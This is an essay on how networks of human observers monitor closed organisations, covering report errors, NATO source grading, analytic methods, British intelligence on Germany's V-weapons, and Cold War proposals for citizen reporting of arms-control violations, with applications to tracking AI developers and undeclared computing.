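# Monitoring closed organisations through networks of human observers, from secret weapons programmes to AI developers and undeclared computing

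## How a network of observers works and where errors enter

In a human observer network, many people each see a small part of an activity because of where they work or live, and they report to a central staff that tries to work out the whole. Wartime resistance movements ran such networks against secret weapons programmes, and arms-control writers have proposed them for checking treaties. People concerned with artificial intelligence (AI) now discuss them as a way to follow what AI developers do and where large stocks of AI chips are. The organisation or state being watched is a closed actor, meaning that it conceals the activity others want to know about. Local observers are the people on the spot, and liaison staff are the central people who receive, question, grade and combine their reports.

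A closed organisation can fence a site and control what it publishes, but it still needs builders, drivers, electricians and clerks, and it has neighbours. Each of these people sees something, but hardly any see enough to be sure, and everyone who handles a report can add an error to it. A miss is a real violation or activity that the network fails to report, and a false alarm is a report of one that did not occur. Staff who act on every rumour will miss little but accuse many innocent people. They can make fewer false accusations by waiting for certainty, but they will then miss more.

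### One report, from sighting to conclusion

Suppose a refrigeration technician goes to repair a pump at a warehouse on the edge of a town, where the owner says he stores furniture. In the plant room she finds a row of chillers far larger than furniture would need. Computer chips turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat, so heavy cooling is one sign of a data centre. Suppose also that the country requires operators to register large stocks of AI chips, and nobody has registered any at this address. The technician may have found undeclared compute, meaning AI chips, data-centre capacity or the use of either, hidden from those entitled to know about it. She may equally have found a cryptocurrency mine, or a cold store whose owner hasn't updated his paperwork.

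The first source of error is lack of access. The maintenance contractor saw the chillers only because a pump broke. Her job took her into the plant room but not the hall behind it, and an operator with its own maintenance crew would have kept her out altogether. What observers miss for lack of access is hard to count because it leaves no report to examine. Lack of access also skews the reports that do arrive towards loading bays and plant rooms and away from server halls and board meetings.

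Next she has to recognise what she is looking at. She knows chillers, so she can judge their size well, but she does not know AI hardware, and inferring a data centre from large chillers takes knowledge outside her trade. A night guard may walk past significant machines for years and think nothing of them, and a nervous neighbour may take an ordinary transformer for something sinister. A careful liaison officer will ask her how many units there were, what was written on the makers' plates and whether the machines were running before asking what she thinks they were for.

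Then she must decide whether to tell anyone. She may keep quiet because she would lose a client, because she signed a confidentiality clause, or because she does not know whom to call. Such silence produces misses. Someone else in her position might cause a false alarm by inventing or embellishing a story for money, attention or revenge, as the informant codenamed Curveball did about Iraqi biological weapons before the 2003 invasion. Rewarding reports reduces silence but also encourages fabrication, so paying more is not a general solution.

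Suppose she tells a union representative that there were about six big units, that perhaps not all of them were running, and that she was in the room for ten minutes. The representative writes three lines to a regional contact, who sends the centre one line, "industrial cooling consistent with AI data centre". Nobody lied, but each person shortened the text and cut the doubts first because they took up the most room. The final line also doesn't show who saw the chillers.

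An officer at the centre has to decide how far to believe a report. He may misplace his trust by believing a technician he has never met because the union representative has given him good reports before, or by rejecting a true report because the name is new to him.

Two more reports then come in, one from a colleague of the representative and one from a local newspaper, and the officer now counts three. If both the colleague and the reporter heard it from the representative, the officer has one sighting that reached him by three routes, which is called circular reporting. Reports are independent when their errors do not share a cause. Reports from two people who each visited the warehouse are still not independent if the same rumour sent them there or the same dummy pipework fooled them both. A clerk at the electricity company who has never heard of the chillers, but mentions a new high-voltage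 connection at that address, adds more evidence than any number of retellings.

The officer also needs the base rate, which is how common the target is among the places or people watched. If one warehouse in a thousand hides chips, and observers wrongly suspect one innocent warehouse in a hundred, the network will produce about ten false alarms for every real find, even if every observer is honest. An officer who forgets the base rate will mistake the technician's general competence for the probability that she is right about this building.

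The last step is attribution, inferring the cause of what the observer saw, including who was responsible and what they intended. Suppose the hall does contain AI chips. They may belong to a tenant the landlord knows nothing about, the operator may have filed the registration with the wrong office, or the operator may have hidden the chips on purpose. The chillers look the same in each case, so an accusation of deliberate concealment would rest on a guess about the cause.

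### Grading the source and the information

Liaison staffs have long tried to limit misplaced trust by rating every report. The best-known scheme, the Admiralty Code or NATO system, originated in the British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division in the Second World War. It rates the source with a letter and the information with a number, each on a six-step scale. In an online working-group forum, Valentina Dragos transcribed the definitions from STANAG 2511, a January 2003 NATO standard on intelligence reports. NATO has since revised the text but kept both scales.

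| Rating | Label | When staff should give it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | A tried source on whom they can depend with confidence |
| B | Usually reliable | Past successes, with some doubt in the particular case |
| C | Fairly reliable | Occasional past use, enough for some confidence |
| D | Not usually reliable | Past use, in which the source failed more often than not |
| E | Unreliable | Past use, in which the source proved to deserve no confidence |
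| F | Reliability cannot be judged | No past use |
| 1 | Confirmed by other sources | Certainty that the report has a different origin from existing information |
| 2 | Probably true | No guarantee of independence, but earlier reports make it likely enough |
| 3 | Possibly true | Too little confirmation, but no conflict with the target's known behaviour |
| 4 | Doubtful | A tendency to conflict with known behaviour |
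| 5 | Improbable | A flat contradiction of earlier reports, or a marked conflict with known behaviour |
| 6 | Truth cannot be judged | No known behaviour to compare it with |

The standard requires staff to judge the letter and number separately, so a report whose truth nobody can assess is rated B6 if it comes from a usually reliable source. The technician's report would probably be rated F6, because she has never reported before and there is no established account of the warehouse to compare with hers. The code is useful for sources who report repeatedly but of little use for a witness who reports only once.

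Grades 3, 4 and 5 depend largely on how well a report fits what the staff already believe about the target. An operator that has kept up an innocent appearance for years has shaped those beliefs, so the first true report against it will look doubtful or improbable. Grade 1 can be misused to give a report too much credit. The standard reserves it for reports whose origins are certainly separate and assigns uncertain cases to grade 2, but a hurried officer who sees two names will easily take them for two origins.

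The code also works only if the people who assign it and the people who read it understand it alike, and experiments suggest they often don't. Baker and colleagues reported in 1968 that people assigning the codes mostly paired matching letters and numbers (A1, B2, C3), as if the two judgements were one. In 1978 Miron and colleagues found signs that the letter influenced raters' choice of number, but not the reverse. In 1975 Samet asked US Army captains to choose which of two camps an enemy was more likely to attack, based on reports with different grades, and then to assign a probability to each grade. In a third of cases, a captain's probabilities contradicted his own choice or did not distinguish between the two reports. In a 2019 review, Irwin and Mandel suggested that B2 is popular because it makes a report look valuable without sounding overconfident, and noted that people interpret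 "usually reliable" very differently.

In 2023 Mandel, Irwin and colleagues showed analysts the same codes twice and asked each time how likely the information was to be accurate. The two answers were closer together when the letter and number matched, as in A1 or E5, than when they clashed, as in A5 or E1. Later experiments, with 74 Canadian and British analysts and then with 175 members of the public, overturned much of that finding. The original measure gave lower error scores to pairs of answers near the ends of the scale, where answers for matching codes tend to fall. Under a measure without this bias, error was lowest for codes that clashed moderately. A reanalysis of the 2023 data gave the same pattern: 0.20 for moderate clashes, 0.23 for strong ones and 0.30 for matching codes, where 0 means the same answer twice.

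So people do interpret the same code differently when they read it again, but nobody has established which codes produce the most change. Analysts and laypeople behaved much alike, although 62 per cent of the analysts said they knew the scales. When asked how trustworthy the information was, analysts rated A5, an improbable report from an excellent source, above E1, a confirmed report from a bad one. The order reversed when they were asked about accuracy, so changing one word in the question changed whether they gave more weight to the source or the report. The participants saw only the codes, so the results do not show how analysts behave when they have the full report. They do give liaison staff good reason to keep the report's text next to the code, with a note of how the observer got the information.

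### From what happened to why

The fundamental attribution error is the habit of explaining other people's behaviour by their character or intentions while underrating their circumstances. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, applied the idea to intelligence work in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, published by the agency's Center for the Study of Intelligence in 1999. In his account, the need to impose order leads people to find causes for events that are accidental or random, and they expect large effects to have large causes. They overestimate how far a foreign government is following a coherent, rational plan, and so overestimate how well they can predict what it will do. They also overrate their own importance, both as a cause of what others do and as its target. An officer reading the technician's report could make all of these mistakes. The chillers may be oversized because a dealer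 was selling off surplus stock, and deliveries may come at night because the town bans lorries by day.

In his 1968 article *Hypotheses on Misperception*, the political scientist Robert Jervis wrote that an actor has to form an image of others and their intentions to predict what they will do. He expected people to see others' behaviour as more centralised and coordinated than it is and, relatedly, to see other states as more hostile than they are. In a passage from his later book on misperception, quoted in Yuqi's online reading notes, he attributed the first error to a drive to force complicated and unrelated events into one pattern. A liaison staff is unusually prone to this error because its job is to fit fragments together. It may hold reports from a company's warehouse, its purchasing office and a subcontractor, and the three people behind the reported events may never have spoken to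 each other.

Jervis and Heuer give analysts a reason to write down the innocent explanation, that what was observed was unplanned, and to test it on the same terms as the others. The bias does not make that explanation more likely, because closed organisations do plan, and hiding a large installation takes some coordination. A staff that discounted every sign of planning would miss the cases it is meant to find.

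Heuer's method for doing so is the analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists all the possible explanations, then all the relevant evidence, and draws a grid with explanations as columns and evidence as rows. She marks in each cell whether the evidence is consistent with the explanation. Evidence that fits every explanation doesn't help her choose between them, however striking it looks. For example, large chillers fit a data centre, a cryptocurrency mine and a cold store. Pipes that carry coolant into racks of machines rule out the cold store but not the other two. The analyst then prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most evidence for it. She checks how much her conclusion depends on one or two items and notes what future observation would overturn it.

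Analysis of competing hypotheses is well established in American and British training material, but there is little evidence that it works. Dhami, Belton and Mandel reviewed the earlier experiments in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (2019) and found that they were small. In one, with 24 people, the method made participants less likely to read new evidence as support for their first guess, but only if they had no analytic experience. Another, with nine groups of three students, had no comparison group working without the method. In two more, with 27 junior engineers, participants who used the method did not consistently outperform those who used one of two other techniques.

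Dhami and colleagues then ran a larger test at a British intelligence organisation. They randomly assigned 50 analysts to half a day of training in the method or to no training, and asked them all which of four fictitious tribes a captured man belonged to. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population (5, 20, 30 and 45 per cent), twelve facts about the man, and how common each characteristic was in each tribe. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability with evidence, the most likely tribe was the one with 30 per cent of the population, at a probability of 46 per cent.

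Training changed how the analysts worked but did not improve their answers. Of the 25 trained analysts, 23 identified all the relevant evidence, compared with 17 of the 25 untrained ones, and 20 considered which items could distinguish the tribes, compared with 8. The right tribe was chosen by 9 of 25 trained analysts and 8 of 24 untrained ones. Only 3 trained analysts used the population shares, compared with 13 untrained ones, and only 5 trained analysts relied on contrary evidence alone, as the method prescribes. The researchers could check the final conclusions of 16 untrained analysts for consistency, and all 16 were consistent, compared with 16 of the 25 trained analysts. The team judged the evidence on confirmation bias to be mixed and warned that the method may add inconsistency and error.

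The neglect of population shares is the most troubling of these results for observer networks, because those shares are the base rate. Heuer's original method has no step for them, and a staff looking for something rare needs one. But the test was a single paper exercise, the analysts averaged 14 months in the job, and the captive had taken a truth serum, so they didn't have to judge whether the source was lying. The experiment is a fair argument against expecting the grid by itself to produce better answers, but a weaker one against the habit of listing rival causes. Almost everyone in both groups listed them, which was easier because the puzzle named all four.

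### Who the observers are

The errors described so far affect some observers' reports more than others, because observers differ greatly in how much they can see, what the law allows them to do and what they stand to gain or lose.

| Observer | Access | Legal position | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Daily sight of one part of the work, and a sense of what is normal there | Contract and confidentiality duties; whistleblower law may protect some disclosures | Pay, career and loyalty favour silence; conscience or a grievance favours speaking |
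| Resident | The outside only: traffic, noise, building work, power lines | Usually free to describe what anyone can see, though a closed state may call it spying | Nuisance, fear or civic duty; a mistaken report often costs little |
| Recruited agent | An insider's access, steered by a handler's questions | A criminal in the eyes of the state concerned | Money, belief, pressure or vanity; payment rewards having something to say |
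| Admitted inspector | The places and times that an agreement allows, usually with notice | Protection and limits both come from the agreement | A professional mandate, and a wish not to lose entry |
| Embedded assessor | Internal material and staff of an AI developer, from a desk inside it | The terms of access, including confidentiality | Professional reputation, against dependence on the host's goodwill |

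An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside an AI developer with access to internal material and staff. Arms-control writers use the term societal verification for checking a treaty through ordinary citizens and employees as well as official inspectors, which combines several of the observer types in the table. Combining them is useful because observers of the same type can share errors. Two employees hear the same rumours at work, and two inspectors may have taken the same guided tour. A resident and an employee are less likely to be wrong for the same reason.

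Recruited agents run the greatest personal risk. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, an article in the CIA journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Thomas Mulligan (2026) writes that an agent caught meeting a handler will, at best, be imprisoned. Mulligan, now a researcher at the RAND Corporation, was a case officer, the CIA's term for someone who recruits and runs agents. He lists the classic motives as money, ideology, compromise and ego, and adds that many people who work on AI have mixed feelings about it. He thinks some of them would be unmoved by an appeal to national rivalry but would respond to one about the danger of the technology. An agent whose pay depends on continued access has a reason to keep reporting after losing it.

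### Machine-made fabrication and the value of a tested source

Mulligan argues that reporting by human beings becomes more valuable now that convincing false text, images and voices are easy to make. One reason he gives is that AI makes technical collection, such as satellite imagery and its analysis, cheap for everybody, so it gives less advantage over rivals, as happened in horse-race betting once every serious gambler had the same statistical models. Information that only a person can obtain, such as a leader's intentions or files on a computer with no network connection, stays scarce. He also argues that a face-to-face meeting, or a package left at an agreed hiding place, now gives an officer better grounds than a voice on the telephone for believing that a message comes from his agent.

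Mulligan's most important point for observer networks is that human sources can help separate real communications from fake ones. In a hypothetical example, a state generates ten fake telephone calls for every real one worth intercepting. Eavesdroppers would collect all eleven but couldn't tell which was real. An insider might know which call was real without knowing what was said, so combining the insider's knowledge with the intercepts would reveal the contents of the real call. A source whose reliability staff have built up and tested over years can thus help authenticate material that can no longer be trusted on its own.

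The strongest objection to Mulligan's argument starts from his own account of fabricators. An agent can give a language model the names of colleagues, the structure of the office and his own past reports, and get back plausible stories to pass on. If he runs the model on his own computer, he avoids the risk of using an outside service. Forging photographs and documents used to require an intelligence agency's help, and few people had the skill to keep up an invented persona through repeated vetting. Mulligan accepts that AI makes both easier and makes fabrication harder to detect with existing methods. A fabricator can therefore manufacture the long, coherent record that earns a source an A rating.

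He replies that AI-made falsehoods may overwhelm technical collection but will not overwhelm human reporting, and that AI can also help vet agents. Small drones could confirm that an agent works where he claims to. One laboratory system told liars from truth-tellers with 98 per cent accuracy, though he expects lower accuracy in the field. He gives no figures on how often agents fabricate reports or how often staff catch them, and he presents the article as an argument about what intelligence services ought to do. His conclusion is strongest where staff can check a source's reports against events the source could not have staged, and much weaker where they mainly compare new reports with old ones from the same person.

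Mulligan acknowledges that cameras, facial recognition and automated analysis of people's movements make it harder to meet an agent unseen. He argues that the value of human reporting depends on what one more report adds, so it can rise even while the supply of reports falls. That reasoning works for a spy service with a few well-placed agents. A network that depends on many people each seeing a little also needs a large supply of reports, and most of its observers, like the technician, have made only one report and have no track record. Reports like hers are now easier to fake, and the staff have no history to test them against, so they have to send someone to look at the chillers or find the clerk at the electricity company.

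## Resistance networks and Germany's secret V-weapons, 1939 to 1944

British intelligence faced the same difficulty in the Second World War, when strangers sent in reports of secret German weapons and staff had to find ways to check them. There turned out to be two weapons, each with a warhead of about a ton. The V-1, or flying bomb, was a small pilotless jet aircraft launched from a ramp. The V-2, which its engineers called the A-4, was a 46-foot rocket that climbed about 80 kilometres and fell faster than sound, so nobody heard it coming. The Germans tested both at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast and planned to fire them at London from northern France.

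For many years the best-known account of the discovery was *Most Secret War*, the memoir of R. V. Jones, the physicist who handled scientific intelligence at the Air Ministry. *R. V. Jones and the Birth of Scientific Intelligence* (Goodchild, 2013) compares the memoir with documents of the time and argues that many more people and organisations did the work than readers had supposed. Basil Collier's official history of Britain's air defence, published in 1957, draws on British files and captured German records. The online library ibiblio hosts the book's chapters *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, *The Flying Bomb* and *The Long-Range Rocket*.

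### Warnings from 1939 to 1943

Soon after war broke out, the British naval attaché in Oslo received an anonymous letter offering a report on German technical work. The writer asked the British to signal interest by changing the opening of a German-language news broadcast. They did so, and the report arrived early in November 1939. Its author was Hans Ferdinand Mayer, a German physicist in Norway on business. He described two kinds of radar, a remote-controlled glider bomb, rockets stabilised by gyroscopes, and an experimental station at Peenemünde.

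Some people in London argued that one man could not know so much unless somebody had briefed him to deceive them. The British then confirmed his claims one at a time. They identified both radars, and in 1942 a raiding party brought back parts of one from the French coast. In 1943 German aircraft attacked ships with the glider bomb. It therefore took nearly four years for an unknown source to build the kind of record that graders look for. Meanwhile the British heard almost nothing more about the rockets. Collier thinks the intelligence services could have discovered something in that time if they had thought it important enough.

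The next warnings came partly from foreign labourers at Peenemünde. Léon-Henri Roth, a young Luxembourger whom the Germans had conscripted after he tried to start a resistance cell, got letters through to his father. Keith Jeffery's official history of MI6, the British foreign intelligence service, also mentions a tip-off from forced labourers. In late 1942 an untested agent sent the first of three reports of rocket trials near Swinemünde, further along the coast. Early in 1943 other informants placed the trials at Peenemünde. The A-4 had made its first successful flight on 3 October 1942, so word of the trials reached London within months.

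The staff could check these reports against what prisoners of war said. Bell (2014), in *Wissen ist menschlich*, a German thesis based on British archives, describes an interrogation centre that held more than 10,000 prisoners during the war. Its staff hid microphones and planted refugees and cooperative prisoners among the others to get them talking. Early in 1943 a senior German officer unwittingly revealed something about unusual missiles. Some accounts name him as General Wilhelm Ritter von Thoma, but others dispute this. A captured officer and a labourer on the Baltic were probably independent sources, so their agreement made the reports considerably more credible. Bell concludes that agents' reports and the secretly recorded conversations together convinced London of the danger.

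Aerial photographs had added little up to then. Photographs of Peenemünde taken in spring 1942 showed heavy construction. In April 1943 interpreters compared them and three later sets with the new reports, but found no decisive sign of rockets. In June, new photographs showed what looked like rockets standing uncamouflaged. An Air Ministry intelligence report of 26 June listed agents, prisoners and photography as the main sources and ruled out the possibility that the Germans had planted the information (summary in German History in Documents and Images, *Miracle Weapons*, 1943).

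On the night of 17 August, 597 British bombers set out for Peenemünde, and 40 did not return. The raid killed 735 people, including some senior technicians. Jones wrote in his memoir that bombs also fell on the camp that housed the foreign labourers, including some who had sent information to London.

### From a building site in Normandy to the Air Ministry

The British discovered the flying bomb's purpose largely through its launch sites. In the summer of 1943 the Germans began work on 96 open-air sites in northern France, using French labourers and sometimes French contractors. In July Daudemard, a railway engineer at Rouen, reported unusual construction in Upper Normandy. He belonged to AGIR, a network of up to 200 informants that the French engineer Michel Hollard had founded in 1941 and kept separate from other resistance groups.

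Hollard went to check an informant's report in person, as a liaison staff would want. According to Normandy Then and Now's *A modest WW2 Resistance hero and the V-1 flying bomb* (2018), he put on blue overalls and pushed a wheelbarrow past German sentries into a site at Bonnetot, between Dieppe and Rouen. He found single-storey buildings joined by cement paths, and blue rope marking out tracks set apart from them. This account comes from a local-history website, and some details may have been embellished over the years.

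In September Hollard reported six sites to MI6, including Bonnetot and Bois Carré, which lay ten miles north-east of Abbeville. His network, AGIR, sent a fuller report on Bois Carré in October. André Comps, one of his agents, sketched the site, and the network reported a concrete platform whose centre line pointed directly at London.

Hollard carried many of the reports himself, crossing the Swiss border on foot 49 times to deliver them to a British attaché. The reports then went to Jones's staff and the photographic interpreters in London. They passed through few people on the way from the workers on the site. The most useful details were a place name, a drawing and a direction, which depended little on anyone's choice of words. A pilot could fly to the place, and an interpreter could compare the drawing with a photograph.

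Collier describes a valuable report on Bois Carré that reached London towards the end of October. He does not name AGIR, but the report matches the network's account. A reconnaissance aircraft photographed the site a few days later. Interpreters saw a platform about 30 feet long and 12 feet wide, aligned on London, three rectangular buildings, and three more shaped like skis laid on their sides. NCAP's *Operation Crossbow*, from a British archive of aerial photographs, gives a slightly different sequence. In this version, an agent reported early in November that a French firm was working on eight sites in the Pas-de-Calais, and photographs then showed that the sites shared a standard design and were deliberately hidden in woods.

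Human reports had cued the photography by showing its users where to look and what to look for. Aircraft had photographed similar, less finished sites as early as September. Once the interpreters knew the pattern, they reviewed the old photographs, obtained new ones, and soon identified 29 sites with ski-shaped buildings. Agents gave approximate locations for 70 to 80 more. The total of roughly 100 to 110 exceeds the 96 sites planned, so the agents' lists probably included some duplicates or other kinds of building. Some accounts credit AGIR alone with reconnoitring 104 V-1 facilities, which also cannot all have been separate ski sites.

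The staff still had to find out what the sites were for. Nobody in France had seen a missile on one of the platforms. British intelligence had spent months watching a German signals regiment that specialised in radar and radio beams, because it expected the regiment to help track any long-range missile. In October the staff received good evidence that the regiment's 14th Company, which had posts along the Baltic coast, was tracking flying bombs from Peenemünde and nearby Zinnowitz.

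Bad weather prevented aircraft from following this up until 28 November. The photographs taken that day showed buildings at Zinnowitz like some of those at Bois Carré, ramps at both Baltic sites pointing in the known direction of the test flights, and a small aircraft on one of the Peenemünde ramps. Interpreters had already noticed such aircraft, with a wingspan of about 20 feet, in older pictures of Peenemünde. This confirmation came about four months after Daudemard's first report. Allied aircraft began bombing the ski sites on 5 December.

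### Reports that mixed the two weapons

Because the Germans were developing both a pilotless aircraft and a rocket at Peenemünde, informants often confused them. In June 1943 a well-placed source reported a winged, rocket-driven "air mine" launched from a catapult. On 12 August another source distinguished the two weapons and used the rocket's correct name, A-4. On 30 August a new source confused them again, but named the launching unit, Flakregiment 155 (W), and its commander, Colonel Wachtel. The source said the regiment would move to France around the beginning of November and man 108 "catapults".

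Collier does not name the source, but the details match a report that Jones's memoir attributes to Jeannie Rousseau, a young Frenchwoman in the Druids network who drew information out of German officers in Paris. She was repeating what others had told her about machines she had not seen in use, so she could easily have merged two weapons into one. She was much more accurate about the unit. Part of Wachtel's regiment did move to northern France towards the end of October, and her figure of 108 catapults was close to the 96 sites planned. Staff who rejected the report because of its muddled technical description would have lost the name of the regiment.

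A report from Belgium in June 1944 had a similar fault. According to Collier's next chapter, London learned on 10 June that a train of 33 wagons had passed through Ghent towards France. Each wagon was nearly 60 feet long and carried three objects that the source called rockets. Three 46-foot rockets would hardly fit on such a wagon, but three flying bombs without their wings would. The source was probably wrong to call them rockets, but the number of objects on each wagon and the wagon's length were enough to correct the mistake.

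### How the estimates of the rocket's weight went wrong

The most serious errors concerned the rocket's size. In April 1943 the War Office warned the Chiefs of Staff about the rocket, and they put Duncan Sandys, a junior minister, in charge of investigating it. Estimates of its size then rose far above the true figure and stayed there for more than a year.

| Date | Source of estimate | Total weight | Warhead |
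|---|---|---|---|
| April 1943 | War Office paper | 9.5 tons | 1.25 tons |
| 14 May 1943 | Sandys | 70 tons | Up to 10 tons |
| 26 June 1943 | Air Ministry scientific intelligence | 40–80 tons | No figure in the summary |
| 28 June 1943 | Sandys | 60–100 tons | 2–8 tons of explosive |
| Early November 1943 | Sir Stafford Cripps, after meeting the experts | 60–70 tons judged feasible | 10 tons |
| 16 July 1944 | Jones | No figure | 3–7 tons |
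| 10 August 1944 | Jones | About 12 tons | About 1 ton |
| Actual weapon | German specification | Nearly 13 tons | Just under 1 ton |

Informants were partly responsible for this. Early reports mentioned warheads with five or ten tons of explosive, while later estimates ranged from ten tons down to a quarter of a ton or less. One prisoner, who also had some plainly far-fetched ideas, thought the rocket might weigh 60 tons. Several informants described large launching devices, though some seem to have meant other weapons.

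The analysts' main error was to assume that the rocket burned cordite, a solid propellant familiar to British experts. The photographs of June 1943 seemed to show an object about 38 feet long and 7 feet across. A cylinder of that size would hold about 41 cubic metres of cordite, weighing more than 60 tonnes. But the A-4 burned alcohol with liquid oxygen, which gave the same thrust for much less weight. The interpreters had also overestimated the rocket's width. Its body was about 5 feet 5 inches across, so their 7-foot cylinder had roughly two-thirds more cross-sectional area.

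One prisoner had told the staff the right fuel. He claimed to have seen a small experimental rocket launched some years earlier and believed that it ran on pure alcohol. He may not have known about the liquid oxygen, and the staff had no particular reason to trust him over the others. According to Bell's summary, Jones described a weapon that only the enemy possesses as the hardest case for intelligence, because the staff must convince their own experts as well as decision-makers. Bell, citing F. H. Hinsley's official history of British intelligence, adds that a liquid-fuelled rocket was then completely new.

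The inflated weight estimate led to further mistakes. The experts thought a rocket that heavy would need a huge mortar or some other launcher, so interpreters wasted much effort searching for one, when the real A-4 could take off from a simple concrete platform. The Ministry of Home Security calculated that a ten-ton warhead might kill 600 people, and by early autumn officials had plans to move 100,000 Londoners to safer areas.

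The weight also made the rocket harder to believe in. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, told a Defence Committee meeting on 29 June 1943 that the story looked like an elaborate hoax. He doubted that the Germans would put so much effort into such an unwieldy weapon. He thought the uncamouflaged objects at Peenemünde looked like bait and might be a cover for a real project, possibly a flying bomb. Sandys replied that nobody would stage a hoax likely to draw a heavy air raid onto such a valuable station, and Jones supported him.

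Cherwell rightly doubted that the Germans had a 60-ton rocket, but he wrongly concluded that they had no rocket at all. In October he still expected the rocket to prove "a mare's nest". CIA's *Review The Mares Nest* also blames the organisation of the inquiry. Jones lacked authority and was often at odds with War Office intelligence, while Sandys had authority but could investigate only the long-range rocket.

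The British began to correct the fuel error in late summer 1943, when one of their fuel experts, I. Lubbock, saw liquid-fuel experiments in the United States and learned that a pump could feed the fuel, replacing heavy bottles of compressed air. Within days of his return he had sketched a liquid-fuelled rocket of about the size seen at Peenemünde. Ten of the eleven members of an expert committee then accepted that a single-stage rocket could carry a warhead of one to five tons for 200 miles. But most experts still believed in the mortar, and the 60-ton estimate persisted into November.

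### Polish observers and the final correction

After the Peenemünde raid the Germans moved rocket trials to Blizna, in occupied Poland. Launches began there in November 1943, but reliable news of them did not reach London until March 1944. The Polish Home Army, the main underground force, had people watch for falling missiles and placed agents inside the German camp. On 20 May a fairly intact rocket fell on the marshy bank of the river Bug. The Home Army secured parts of it, and specialists in Warsaw analysed them in secret. By the end of June the Poles had sent London enough evidence to make it almost certain that the Germans were testing the A-4 at Blizna.

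In July the head of the local organisation cycled about 200 miles with documents and rocket fragments to a landing ground that the Germans used by day. The Allied aircraft that came for him got stuck in the mud and took off on the fifth attempt. He reached Britain on 28 July and refused to tell British officers anything until he had reported to his Polish superior. His information showed that many of the rockets were bursting too early, so the weapon was not yet ready.

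His arrival was one of several things that corrected the estimate. A test rocket had landed in Sweden on 13 June, and two British officers who inspected the wreckage found hints that it used liquid oxygen. Prisoners and documents captured in Normandy revealed how the Germans launched the rocket. Collier gives most credit to the staff's decision to re-examine all the evidence on the assumption that the oxidiser was liquid oxygen. Jones reported the correct weights on 10 August, and reconstruction of the rocket that fell in Sweden soon supported his figures. The first V-2s reached England on 8 September.

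The staff had taken about eight months from the first successful A-4 flight to photograph the rocket, and about 22 months to get its weight right. They had that long mainly because the Germans, who had hoped to open fire around the end of 1943, were delayed by rockets breaking up in flight. Bell gives intelligence more credit, arguing that it made possible countermeasures that delayed both weapons and reduced the damage. The raids did disrupt the German programme, but the Germans would have had to deal with the technical failures even without the raids.

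### What the observers contributed, and what it cost them

Other sources could not easily have replaced the observers in the early stages. Bell notes that German radio traffic contained no explicit references to the weapons while they were still secret and not yet in service. Photographs were useful only if interpreters had reason to suspect they were looking at something new. According to Weapons and Warfare, an unsigned military-history site, Bletchley Park first intercepted a special Enigma key for messages between Peenemünde and Blizna in June 1944, three months after reliable human reports of the trials there had reached London.

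Human observers remained useful after the V-2 attacks began. British radar and sound-ranging stations had been set up to face northern France, but most of the rockets came from around The Hague, too far away for the stations to locate the launch points accurately. High-altitude photographs could hardly show the sites. Dutch people nearby could see and hear the launches. They recorded nearly every one and sent their observations to Britain almost immediately.

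The Germans weakened the French networks by restricting who could see the work. In December 1943 General Erich Heinemann, whose corps was responsible for both weapons, toured the ski sites and found them conspicuous and full of French workers who might be spies. From January, work on them continued only as a decoy. The Germans built simpler launch sites from prefabricated parts and admitted only people with special passes. They withdrew the French labourers quietly so that the old sites would still seem important.

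In February 1944 agents sent only vague reports of the new sites. Interpreters did not see one in a photograph until 27 April, according to Air Marshal Roderic Hill's official despatch in The Gazette. By 12 June they had found 66 of the roughly 150 that the Germans seem to have planned. Between January and 12 June the Allies dropped another 20,000 tons of bombs on the abandoned ski sites. The earlier reports had been accurate, but the staff kept acting on them after the observers who could have corrected them lost access. The bombing may still have been useful, since Collier thinks Heinemann might have used the ski sites if the Allies had left them alone.

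The Germans also hunted the observers. *The guardian angel of the V1s*, on the French government history site Chemins de mémoire, describes a police force and a special court whose sole task was to protect the V-weapon sites in France. German military intelligence at Arras badly damaged several networks that were reporting on the construction work, including one called Mithridate. Over the whole war, 127 of Mithridate's 1,987 accredited agents died and another 208 survived deportation, together about one in six. The Germans arrested Hollard in February 1944 and sent him to Neuengamme concentration camp, which he survived. Rousseau survived three camps, and Roth died in March 1945, aged 22.

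## Citizen reporting of arms-control violations

The German occupiers regarded Hollard, Rousseau and the Polish couriers as spies. In the late 1950s two American writers on disarmament, Lewis Bohn and Seymour Melman, separately proposed making similar reporting lawful. A government that signed a disarmament treaty would ask its citizens to report violations, including its own, to an international body. Melman, who taught at Columbia University, called this "inspection by the people".

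The physicist Leo Szilard argued for a public role in monitoring as early as 1946, according to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian, 2023). *Inspection for Disarmament* (Melman, 1958) gave a practical reason to expect such monitoring to work. It estimated that an attacker would need 200 to 400 large missiles to devastate one of the world's larger land areas, and that building them would take 40,000 to 80,000 worker-years. A secret programme of that size would need thousands of people in many trades, and a single defector could reveal it. RAND's *Psychological inspection* (1960) describes the approach as looking for violations in people rather than in places.

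Insiders could also report what visiting inspectors missed. Melman mentions a small arms workshop hidden inside a leather tannery. The tannery smelled so bad that the inspecting officers would not go in, but the people who worked there would have known about the workshop.

### How the system would work

Under these proposals, each government that signed the treaty would write its terms into national law. Reporting a violation would become a right and a duty, so a machinist who disclosed a hidden missile workshop would be obeying the law instead of betraying a secret. The law would also forbid the state and employers from punishing him. An international inspectorate would publish an address for reports, explain what to look for, and send staff to check the reports it received.

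The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn drafted clauses on citizen reporting for a revised United Nations Charter in their book *World Peace Through World Law*. Anyone who knew of a violation would have to report it immediately to a UN inspection service. The General Assembly would make rules for rewarding people who reported violations and for granting them and their families asylum. No nation could penalise them, directly or indirectly. Bohn wanted governments to make it a crime to hide knowledge of a violation from the inspectorate, and he wanted a government's failure to publicise that law to count as a major breach of the treaty.

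Szilard (1961), in *On Disarmament*, wrote that inspection looked almost impossible only because people tried to write a foolproof treaty that spelled out every measure. In his story collection *The Voice of the Dolphins*, published the same year, he suggested a tax-free reward of one million dollars for an informant. The accused government would pay the reward and get it back if the information proved false.

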